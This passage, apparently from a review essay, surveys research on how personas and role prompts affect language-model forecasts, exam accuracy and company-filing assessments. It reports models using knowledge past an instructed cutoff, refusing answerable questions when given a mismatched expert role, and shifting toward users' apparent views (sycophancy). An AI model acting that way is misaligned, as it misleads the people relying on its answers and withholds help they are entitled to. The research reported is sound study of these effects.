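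The baseline prompt probably included a role too. The sample prompt opens with a statement that the model is taking part in the European Central Bank's survey, and the persona description comes later in a separate block. If the researchers removed only that block, as their account suggests, the no-persona runs still gave the model the role of a professional forecaster, and this study, like the US one, tested only the effect of adding a biography.

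The paper also leaves out the number that would show how much of the spread came from the personas. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the 0.030 points must be run-to-run noise. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

variance across personas = run-to-run variance + variance due to the personas

If repeated runs without a persona had a standard deviation of 0.025 points, the personas themselves would contribute a standard deviation of √(0.030² − 0.025²), or about 0.017 points. If the repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.030, the personas would contribute nothing. Iadisernia and Camassa report the spread for personas and for humans but not for the no-persona runs, although they collected 100 of these runs in each round, enough to calculate it.

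### Look-ahead leakage

Most of the rounds in both simulations took place before the models' training data ended, so a model asked to forecast 2009 may have been trained on text about the recession. This use of knowledge from after the forecast date, called look-ahead leakage, can make a model look much better at forecasting than it would be in practice.

Hansen and colleagues told the model in their prompt to ignore anything it could not have known at the time. But Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models can recall exact economic values from the period their training data covers, even when told to respect an earlier cutoff date.

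Leakage can also be partial. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that models recalled some recent statistics precisely and older ones less well. When wrong, the models tended to blend first estimates with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for adjacent periods. Such a blend contains some hindsight even when the model cannot reproduce the exact number.

Language models can forecast much less accurately in real time than when they are told to pretend it is a past date. For the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When the model was told to pretend it was a past date, its forecasts had been about as good as standard benchmarks. More recent systems with web search do better. In the live test that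 Zhao and colleagues ran from late 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 matched the professional consensus.

Leakage affects forecasts both with and without a persona, so it does not automatically favour either. It can hide a difference in accuracy, because a model that has memorised the outcome can reproduce it with or without the persona. It can also create a difference if a real economist's name or a particular job title makes the model draw more on what it memorised about the period. The persona would then appear to improve accuracy on past dates but would lose that advantage on future ones.

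### Recall tests and rounds after the training data

Hansen and colleagues checked for leakage by asking the model for the value of each series in each quarter, without giving it any data. Its answers were on average 16.82 times further from the truth than its current-quarter forecasts. They concluded that the model was forecasting rather than reproducing memorized values.

The average again hides large differences between series. For real GDP, the recalled values were 38 times worse than the forecasts. They were 3% worse for unemployment, 9% better for the three-month Treasury bill rate, and 28% better for the ten-year Treasury bond rate. For these familiar rates, the model's memory was about as accurate as its forecasts, so the test can't rule out that the forecasts relied on memory.

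A recall test also addresses only part of the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses one regression to test whether a model has memorised an outcome and another to test whether that memory influences its forecast. A model could fail to recall a number but still have learned that a recession was coming, which would be enough to improve a forecast for the following year.

One pattern in the US simulation looks like hindsight of this sort. After the financial crisis, when short-term interest rates were near zero, the human panel repeatedly predicted that they would rise within a year. Rates stayed near zero until the Federal Reserve began raising them in 2015, and the simulated panel's forecasts did too, even though its prompts contained the human panel's predictions of a rise. The model may have extrapolated from recent data, but knowledge of the outcome would produce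 the same forecasts.

Testing on rounds from after the training data ended is safer because the outcomes can't have leaked from that data. Hansen and colleagues did this for 2024, when the human median was often more accurate than the simulated one, but four quarters are too few for firm conclusions. The simulated panel's average error for the current quarter was 0.00 for all seven components of real GDP. No forecaster is that accurate, so either something went wrong in the scoring or the prompt already contained the published values, which using recent rounds does not prevent.

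Iadisernia and Camassa had six such rounds, from the start of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and found accuracy broadly similar to that in earlier rounds. GPT-4o's average error for current-year inflation was 0.10 points, against 0.01 for the human median, but for next year's inflation it was 0.13, against 0.19. The earlier rounds do not suggest much leakage either. They cover the 2022 surge in prices, which a model drawing freely on memorized data would have predicted, yet GPT-4o's error for next year's inflation averaged 0.95 points, almost as large as the human panel's 1.00.

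Neither team published a comparison of persona and no-persona prompts for the later rounds alone. The European accuracy test pools all 50 rounds, and the American one ends in 2023. The later rounds would also have been too few to detect an effect of a few hundredths of a point.

### Changing the date and nothing else

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, devised a test for leakage that doesn't require knowing what a model remembers. They give a model three current figures for the US economy (the Federal Reserve's interest rate, GDP growth and inflation) and ask for a forecast one year ahead. Then they send the same prompt but claim that the date is February 2030. Both times, they tell the model to use no knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date. If the model follows this instruction, the claimed date should make no difference,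 because the figures and the permitted knowledge are the same in both cases.

The researchers ran this test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 answers for each version of the prompt. They used three open-weight models: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model failed the test for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of dates tested.

One example of the problem is November 2008, when the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts. When it gave the date as 2030, they gave more weight to inflation. The figures for May 2021 also combined low growth with high inflation, but with the real date the models predicted a recovery from the pandemic and faster growth. For 2010 to 2012, interest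 rate forecasts were almost always close to zero with the real date and often higher with the fake one. Hansen and colleagues' simulated panel correctly predicted that rates would stay low in the same period.

In a second version of the test, the cutoff is the same as the real forecast date, as in an ordinary simulation. The models failed this version too, but the failure is harder to interpret. A model's training data contain a great deal about the circumstances of 2021 and nothing about those of 2030, so its forecasts may differ even if it uses no information from after the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. It also makes accuracy on past dates a poor guide to accuracy on future ones. Some answers, however, clearly used later information. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

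A failed test suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a model might react to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts for different future dates. Those forecasts also differed, but usually by much less than the forecasts for real and fake dates. A model could also pass despite leakage if it used the leaked information in both versions and made the same forecasts.

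The tests did not include GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. The prompts in the survey simulations also contained far more information than three figures, which leaves less for a model to fill in from memory. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that researchers could run a fake-date test on each simulated forecaster separately, although this would require a very large number of model calls. Such a test would show whether hindsight affects the forecasts of some personas more than others.

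## Expert roles on questions with known answers

Few researchers have tested roles on forecasts, but many have tested them on exam questions. The answers to these questions are already known, so researchers can score a model immediately. They can also match the role to the subject, such as a physicist for physics questions. Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended expert roles, and most of the evidence for and against that advice comes from exam questions.

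### Early gains from role-play

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, reported large gains with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. A maths-teacher role raised its accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, from 53.5% to 63.8%. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, a teacher role raised accuracy from 23.8% to 84.2%.

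To build these prompts, the researchers described an excellent teacher, had the model reply in character, and put the most convincing reply in front of every question. The single line "From now on, you are a math teacher" raised accuracy on AQuA to 57.1%, about a third of the gain from the full prompt. The role's expertise mattered even less than the prompt's format. In the full format, accuracy was 59.8% with either a police officer or a farmer as the role, and 60.2% with a mathematician.

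Kong and colleagues concluded that the role prompts worked by triggering step-by-step reasoning. On the last-letter task, the model normally answered straight away and was usually wrong, but when given the role of a teacher, it worked through the words one at a time. Using "Let's think step by step" instead of a role also raised accuracy, to 53.2%. Many newer models already reason before answering, so they have less to gain from prompts that trigger reasoning.

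Later tests were less favourable. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Across open models from four families, no role did significantly better than the question alone, and some did worse. Roles matched to the question's field scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than other roles. Kim, Yang and Jung, in *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword*, investigated the drawbacks of matched roles and proposed combining answers produced with and without a role.

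### Matched experts on harder questions

*Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School study by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), reports a more demanding test of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% right, and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. Another 300 questions, on engineering, law and chemistry, came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

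Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, which averages out most of the run-to-run noise. The expert prompts began "You are a world-class expert in" and named a field. The baseline had no expert persona, but it was not entirely neutral, because it used a standard system prompt that calls the model "a very intelligent assistant".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy over the baseline. This was true however closely the persona's field matched the question, as in the comparison of physics, maths and economics experts on physics questions.

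Basil and colleagues found no significant gain from any expert persona on MMLU-Pro for five of the six models, and they counted nine significant declines. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was more accurate with all five expert personas, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). The five gains are not independent evidence, because all five are measured against the same baseline answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gain, so the researchers suspect the gains reflect a quirk of the older model.

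The results do not rule out modest benefits. The interval for the engineering expert extends almost 6 points on either side of the estimate, because asking the same 300 questions repeatedly does not add new questions to the sample. If the other intervals are about as wide, the study would usually have failed to detect a real gain of 3 or 4 points.

A larger study suggests that any average gain is smaller than that. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. They proposed three criteria for a well-behaved model:

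- **Expertise advantage:** an expert persona should score at least as well as no persona.
- **Robustness:** irrelevant details, such as the persona's name, should make no difference.
- **Fidelity:** personas with more relevant expertise or more education should score higher.

Expert personas met the first criterion on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Tasks with no significant difference count as successes, so these rates are higher than the share of tasks that improved. Llama-3.1-70B did best. With moderately specialised experts, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With highly specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

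Fidelity was weak. When the researchers pooled all models and tasks, each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, each step towards the question's field added 0.2, and each step in specialisation added 0.8.

Even the gains from specialised experts may come from hints in the personas rather than from the role. Another model wrote a separate persona for each question, imitating examples from the researchers. One example, for a problem about colliding carts, is an expert in "elastic collisions", which names the physics needed. Another is an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is practically an instruction for answering. Fixed roles such as "expert in physics" give much less of a hint, and their average benefit was not significant.

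### Choosing the best role afterwards

The most favourable recent results come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. Their prompts beat the better of two baselines without a role in about two-thirds of the model-benchmark pairs.

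However, the researchers reported only the best-scoring role prompt for each combination. For the open models, they tested two roles in three positions, so they compared six role prompts with two baselines. If the eight prompts' scores differed only by luck, a role prompt would score highest three-quarters of the time. The role prompts' two-thirds win rate is therefore not evidence that roles help.

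Their largest gain, 44 percentage points, probably comes more from scoring than from reasoning. With the step-by-step baseline, Gemma 3 12B got only 23% on AQuA, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The same model got 85% on another set of maths word problems. The scoring program looked for the first text that resembled a valid answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may often have misread the baseline responses.

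To measure what a perfect choice of role could achieve, Zheng and colleagues picked the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing the results. Accuracy rose significantly, but this method also counts lucky answers. If a model had only a 2% chance of answering a question correctly with each role, independently of the others, at least one of the 162 roles would produce a correct answer 96% of the time.

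A user has to choose the role before knowing the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to choose it, including training a classifier to predict which roles would succeed on a given question. Most did barely better than choosing at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse, so the best role for a question is close to unpredictable. Basil and colleagues likewise found that personas could greatly raise or lower accuracy on individual questions but hardly changed the average.

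### When extra text lowers accuracy

Irrelevant details can also change a model's answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried 12 names and six favourite colours, with prompts as simple as "Your favorite color is green." Depending on the model, these details had a significant effect on performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

Those figures exaggerate the usual effect, because the researchers compared the baseline with the worst name or colour in each set. If names had no effect and each had a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful, at least one of 12 independent names would appear harmful 26% of the time. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average when the researchers pooled the results, so selecting the worst case does not explain all of the harm.

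Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that expert roles help on some kinds of task and hurt on others. By alignment they mean following the style, format and safety rules that developers train into a model. A detailed "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas also raised the scores that another model gave for writing and for extracting information from text.

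On MMLU, in contrast, a minimal persona such as "You are a mathematician" reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long description reduced it to 66.3%. The table shows how much the loss varied between models.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, default prompt | With a matched persona | Average across 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
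| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. Their scoring method allows another explanation. They counted as the model's answer whichever letter, A, B, C or D, had the highest probability of coming next, rather than having the model write a response. A persona that makes the model more likely to begin its response with a sentence could change those probabilities without impairing recall.

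One result for Llama-3.1-8B supports this explanation. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Lost knowledge should lower a score only to the level of guessing, whereas a bias towards one letter could push it lower. The persona for those questions described a helpful assistant, not a social scientist. The experiment shows that personas can disrupt an immediate choice of letter in small models, but it is weak evidence that they would harm a forecast written after some reasoning.

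### Toddlers, laypeople and the wrong expert

Roles that imply ignorance lower accuracy more consistently. Basil and colleagues told models to be a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a toddler, described as a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". On GPQA Diamond, all three personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson personas lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. Overall, the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*.

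The only significant gain from any persona on GPQA Diamond came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). Among dozens of comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments also found that novice roles lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.3% on AQuA as a "math rookie", 8 points below its score without a role. Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur" in their prompts for six models on three benchmarks, and accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. The drop may be somewhat inflated because they had selected the best-scoring expert prompts.

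An expert role cannot supply facts that a model never learned. It can help only where the model normally fails to use something it has learned, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when it skipped the steps of the last-letter task. A toddler role can make a model worse even where an expert role can't make it better, because a model needs no new knowledge to give a wrong answer it would normally avoid.

Experiments with weak personas suggest that a model's default is already close to its best. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), models playing a strong maths student behaved much as they did by default, while playing a weak student reduced accuracy by an amount that varied by model. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) describes some newer reasoning models that still reasoned coherently at a level well beyond their assigned role.

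A mismatched expert role can also make a model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a role from the wrong field, it refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A forecasting model with a mismatched role could likewise leave many questions unanswered. If it mostly skipped the hard ones, its score on the rest would overstate its accuracy.

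### From right answers to probabilities

Exam results are better evidence of whether a role adds knowledge than of whether it changes a forecast. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, gives the example of asking a lawyer or a doctor for the capital of the UK, where "the role shouldn't matter". But two competent economists forecasting next year's unemployment rate can know the same facts and still disagree about how much weight to give a fall in job vacancies. A role could change the weight a model gives such evidence without causing any factual error.

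Exam scores also don't reflect changes in confidence that leave the chosen answer the same. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and adding a role lowers that to 60%. The model still chooses the correct answer, so its exam score doesn't change. If the question were a forecast, the model's Brier score (its squared error) would rise from 0.01 to 0.16.

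Direct evidence on how roles affect confidence is limited and mixed. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), telling a model that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made little difference to its stated confidence, accuracy or calibration. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found larger effects with expert and layperson personas in Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3. The models overestimated how well experts would perform and underestimated how well laypeople would, although their actual accuracy was similar with each persona. The short superforecaster persona likewise made real forecasts bolder but hardly more accurate.

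## Same evidence, different role

An audit with pinned evidence gives every role the same source material and changes only the role prompt, so unlike an exam score, it can show whether a role changes how a model weighs evidence. In the largest such audit, *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), twelve open-weight models assessed 3,575 company filings in nine investor roles and a neutral one.

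### A score that should stay neutral

The filings are annual and quarterly reports from 2013 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. For each filing, a model returned two scores between −1 (bearish) and +1 (bullish). The personalised score could reflect the investor's outlook. The evidence score was supposed to reflect what a neutral analyst would conclude from the text alone, and the instructions said it must not depend on any role or user. The main results concern the evidence score, so a shift caused by the role means the model did not follow this instruction.

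Some of the roles imply a stance, such as the short seller and the "long-only" investor, who buys shares and never bets against them. Others, such as the credit analyst, are closer to expert roles. The neutral prompt also assigns a role, "a careful financial analyst", and tells the model to reason only from the evidence. The audit therefore measures the effect of replacing one role with another, as many forecasting comparisons do.

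### Three versions of the prompt

The models read excerpts, not whole filings. A search program split each filing into passages of roughly 400 tokens (words or parts of words) and retrieved the eight that best matched a query. The three versions of the experiment differed in what the query contained and where the investor's outlook appeared in the prompt.

In the first version, the role was part of the query, so different roles could receive different passages. The short seller got 20.9% of its passages from the section on risk factors, compared with 13.9% for the neutral analyst. A lower score from the short seller could therefore reflect more negative passages, a more negative interpretation of them, or both.

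In the second version, the program ran one neutral query per filing and gave every role the same eight passages. Any remaining systematic difference between roles had to come from how the model interpreted the passages.

The third version used the same passages but gave the outlook to the user instead of the assistant. The model played the neutral analyst, and the prompt added a short profile of the person it was helping. The model served a "tail-risk-focused" user, one worried about rare but severe losses, instead of playing an activist short seller itself. This imitates a chatbot that remembers a customer's preferences from earlier conversations.

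To estimate each role's effect, Asaad and colleagues fitted a regression of this form for each model and version:

score = the filing's own level + effect of the role + error

Every filing in the analysis has a score for every role. A role's estimated effect is its score minus the neutral score on the same filing, averaged over all filings. An effect of −0.20 means the role lowered the score by 0.20 on average. Differences between strong and weak companies can't distort the result, because the method compares each filing only with itself.

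### How far the scores moved

The headline figures cover four roles: short seller, risk manager, long-only investor and ESG investor, who screens companies on environmental, social and governance grounds. When roles could affect retrieval, these four changed the evidence score by an average of 0.20, ignoring direction. The average was 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other models in between.

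With pinned evidence, an average of 69% of the effect remained, ranging from 44% to 89% across models. Most of the movement therefore came from interpretation. The 69% is an average of percentages, so it weights small and large effects equally. The average published shift fell from 0.20 to 0.16, so about 81% of the total movement remained.

The four headline roles are not typical of the nine. Five roles had a matching user profile, and Asaad and colleagues left out one of these, the momentum trader, because its effect was close to zero. Across all nine roles, the average movement with role-based retrieval was 0.12. The next table shows the shifts with pinned evidence, averaged from the published results for each model.

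| Role | Average shift across 12 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | −0.26 | −0.72 | +0.01 |
| Risk manager | −0.25 | −0.57 | +0.12 |
| Momentum trader | −0.05 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Value investor | −0.04 | −0.28 | +0.06 |
| ESG investor | −0.03 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Sell-side analyst (writes research for a broker's clients) | −0.03 | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| Retail investor | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
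| Credit analyst | +0.05 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Long-only investor | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.17 |

Two roles account for most of the change in scores, and both prompts direct the model to look for problems. The other roles had small effects on average, but larger ones in some models. Roles appear to have almost no effect on Gemma 4 31B in the headline figures, but the credit analyst role raised its score by 0.17 with pinned evidence and by 0.30 with role-based retrieval. This is possibly because a credit analyst asks whether a company can repay its debts, and most large companies can. If so, the role changed the question the model was answering more than it changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

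Larger models were not reliably steadier. The headline average was 0.30 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.14 for the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. The models' stated confidence stayed at around 0.7 to 0.8 whatever the role, so a user would not have noticed the instability from it.

A shift can reverse a recommendation, as it did with passages from a Coca-Cola quarterly report. The passages described $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion for 2007 to 2009 alone. The long-only investor scored the evidence at +0.20, called the tax dispute manageable, and recommended buying. The short seller scored the same passages at −0.30, suggested that management was too optimistic about the dispute, and recommended selling.

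This is an extreme case, chosen because the two roles disagreed more about this filing than about any other. The choice of passages also mattered unusually much. The scores were 1.20 apart when each role had its own passages, and giving both roles the same passages removed 58% of that gap. Asaad and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to interpretation, but by their figures interpretation accounts for only 42% of it.

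### Job titles and instructions

The role prompts include instructions as well as job titles. The short-seller prompt instructs the model to probe for "accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", and the long-only investor prompt instructs it to "lean toward identifying upside drivers". A model that followed these instructions would shift its scores even if the job title had no effect. Asaad and colleagues did not test the titles alone, and they used one wording per role, so the audit can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the instructions.

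A small experiment with GPT-4o hints at how much such instructions can matter. *LLM Alignment Experiment* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked for the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the audience as a researcher or a policy-maker, and in half of the conditions it added that the model was trying to reassure that person.

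The choice of audience made little difference to the probability. Asking for reassurance raised it by nearly 30% (apparently percentage points) for both audiences. Each condition had only eight runs, on one question that has no outcome yet and no agreed definition of "solved". The experiment varied the intended reader rather than the model's role, so it didn't test a persona. It does suggest that a prompt can shift a forecast substantially by stating what the answer should achieve.

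### The assistant's role and the user's profile

The outlook had much less effect on the evidence score when the prompt assigned it to the user instead of the assistant. Between the short-seller role and the matching user profile, the effect fell by 51% to 87% across the twelve models, with a median of 73%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the shift in the score fell from 0.195 to 0.045. On the Coca-Cola report, the evidence scores with different user profiles all fell between +0.10 and +0.20, and every recommendation was to hold.

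Asking for two scores let the model reflect the user's preferences in a separate score, which could explain part of the reduction. But in a further check on two models, the user profile produced a shift only 16% to 39% as large as the role's, whether the model gave one score or two.

The two versions still differ in wording, not just in where the investor text appears. The role gives instructions ("Probe for..."), while the profile describes a person's habits. The profile version also restores the neutral analyst's instruction to reason only from the evidence, which the investor roles had replaced. That instruction alone might bring scores closer to neutral. A cleaner test would keep it in every prompt and use the same description of the investor for both the assistant and the user.

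A study of environmental attitudes suggests that the advantage of user profiles depends on the model. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental awareness and tested roles on three of the models. They assigned six professional roles to the model ("You are a CFO") and then to the user ("I am a CFO"). The survey scores emotional concern and beliefs separately, each from 0 to 10. The table shows the average straight-line distance that the pair of scores moved from the baseline.

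| Model | Role assigned to the model | Role claimed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

The user's role had 42% less effect than the model's own role for GPT-5.2, and 15% more for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kunkel and colleagues treat shifts towards the user's apparent views as sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A forecasting tool that keeps its own role neutral could therefore still give a chief financial officer and an environmental campaigner different answers.

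The scores mostly shifted in predictable directions. The role of an employee at an environmental organisation raised both scores in all three models. The CFO role changed them less and often lowered them. The questions were about attitudes, such as whether the state of the environment is worrying, and the prompts did not require neutrality, so a model that answered like a campaigner was following its prompt. The company-filing audit is a harder test because the role affected scores that were supposed to be independent of it.

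### No correct answer to compare with

Asaad and colleagues use the neutral analyst's score as a reference point but do not claim that it is correct. If the short seller's score is lower, the short seller may be too pessimistic or the neutral analyst too optimistic.

Even prompts without a persona can produce slanted probabilities. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a situation would turn out well and, separately, that it would turn out badly. The two answers should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to more than 100% for 14 of the 16 models, including 110% for GPT-5.4, but to about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

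Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism. But a model that overestimates whichever outcome appears in the question, good or bad, would also exceed 100%. Either way, a forecast can depend on which outcome appears in the question. The discrepancy disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, because the models then repeated that number.

Roles also seem to matter less when the source material settles the answer. Asaad and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in a smaller audit of documents paired with their own conclusions, such as a government report and its official summary. The model judged whether each document supported its conclusion, and every document did. Roles typically shifted the evidence score by 0.024 for government reports and 0.012 for court opinions, compared with 0.14 for company filings.

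For sets of medical trials and their published syntheses, however, the typical shift was 0.114, nearly as large as for the filings. The three roles were a clinician, a patient advocate and a payer, such as an insurer. Replacing these roles with user profiles reduced the shift by only 11%, so both the size of a role's effect and the benefit of a user profile vary with the material.

One part of the company-filing audit compares the scores with real outcomes. For each role, Asaad and colleagues ranked the filings by evidence score and measured share returns over the following year. Companies in the top fifth beat those in the bottom fifth by an average of 2.96 percentage points across roles and models. The gap was 2.72 points for the short seller, even though that role lowered the scores substantially. So a role can shift a model's scores while leaving much of their ranking intact. The risk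 manager was the exception, with a gap of only 0.08 points.

These results don't show whether any role improved accuracy, because the researchers report no equivalent figure for the neutral analyst. The gaps in returns could also reflect look-ahead leakage, since all the filings date from 2024 or earlier. The role effects hardly changed when the researchers hid the companies' identities, so memorized information about particular firms probably didn't cause the shifts in scores.

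### Large shifts and null results on accuracy

Personas had no detectable effect on accuracy in the tests on resolved questions or in the European survey simulation, but the short-seller role clearly changes how a model reads a filing. These findings are compatible, partly because the experiments used different kinds of role. Schoenegger and colleagues used personas of skilled forecasters, and Iadisernia and Camassa removed personas with opinions from their survey panel. In the filings audit, roles with an explicit focus on bad news caused the largest shifts, while the sell-side analyst role had an average effect close to zero.

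The tasks also differ. A forecasting question is about whether a specific event will happen by a specific date, and a survey respondent predicts a number that can later be checked against official statistics. The evidence score is a rating of how promising a company looks, with no event, date or unit. Reasonable analysts can disagree about that rating, so a role can affect it more. A shift of 0.26 on this scale does not correspond to any particular change in a probability.

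A change in probability caused by a role is not necessarily an error. For example, if a model's probabilities for a set of good outcomes are 5 percentage points too high on average, and a short-seller role lowers each one by 10 points, they become 5 points too low on average. The Brier score stays the same because the change is 2 × (−0.10) × 0.05 + 0.10² = 0. The same role would worsen the score by 0.01 if the original probabilities had no average bias, and improve it by 0.01 if they were 10 points too high on average.

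Prompting an overoptimistic model to act as a risk manager might improve its forecasts, but the same prompt could make forecasts worse if a later version of the model no longer had that bias.

### What happens inside the model

Occupational roles leave a distinct trace in the internal activity of two small models, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found. They summarise each trace as a role vector, which averages the change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

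role vector = weighted average of (activations with the role − activations with the default prompt)

To calculate it, the researchers had the model answer 90 questions, 15 from the occupation's own field and 75 from other fields. They subtracted the default activations on the same question, which removes much of the effect of the subject matter. Another model graded how strongly each answer expressed the role. The researchers excluded answers with low grades, gave more weight to those with the highest grade, and weighted the two groups of questions equally.

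The researchers repeated the extraction 30 times for each of six roles and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the results agreed. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. With random sampling on, each role's average similarity was between 0.90 and 0.98.

The trace is small, about a tenth the size of a typical activation, and much of it is common to all six roles. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a Gemma model, reports that the assistant's usual traits and identity remain in its role-played personas.

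Adding a role vector to a model's activations can make it play a role without a role prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as with a role prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were almost as stable but the gain was at most 7 percentage points, so a stable vector does not guarantee a strong effect on what the model writes.

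None of this shows that a role adds knowledge. The grader judged whether an answer sounded like the occupation and made sense, not whether it was correct, so an answer could express the role of a law professor perfectly and still get the law wrong. The selection of answers also favours vocabulary, habits of argument and other features that make text sound like a lawyer's or a professor's.

Steering a model towards a role can still improve its answers on some tests. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports that a related method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 31.9% to 39.8%. The method adjusts the model's activations, so it most likely helped the model use abilities it already had.

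A role can also keep a model from stating facts it was trained on. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained a model on facts from 2025 and on the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. With no system prompt, the model never refused to answer questions about those facts. When the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3, it refused 17% of the time, on the grounds that the events were too recent.

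A study of search ranking may help explain how a role can change the way a model reads a document. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether documents were relevant to a query, in the role of either a capable or an unreliable search assistant. They then copied activations from the capable-role run into the unreliable-role run, one location at a time, to see which locations restored the better answer.

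Copying the activations for the role description had an effect in the network's early layers, and copying those for the task instruction had some effect in the middle layers. Copying those for the document or the query did almost nothing. The role seems to change how this model carries out the instruction more than how it represents the document. A short-seller role might likewise change how heavily a tax dispute counts in the score without changing how the model represents the dispute, but nobody has run this test on investor roles or forecasts.

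## Panels of personas and whether averaging them helps

If different roles lead a model to weigh the same evidence differently, a user can put the question to several personas and average the answers, as an organisation might consult several experts. An average usually beats a typical single forecast, however the forecasts were produced. It is harder to tell whether averaging across personas helps more than averaging repeated answers to one plain prompt.

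### The Delphi method and its simulated version

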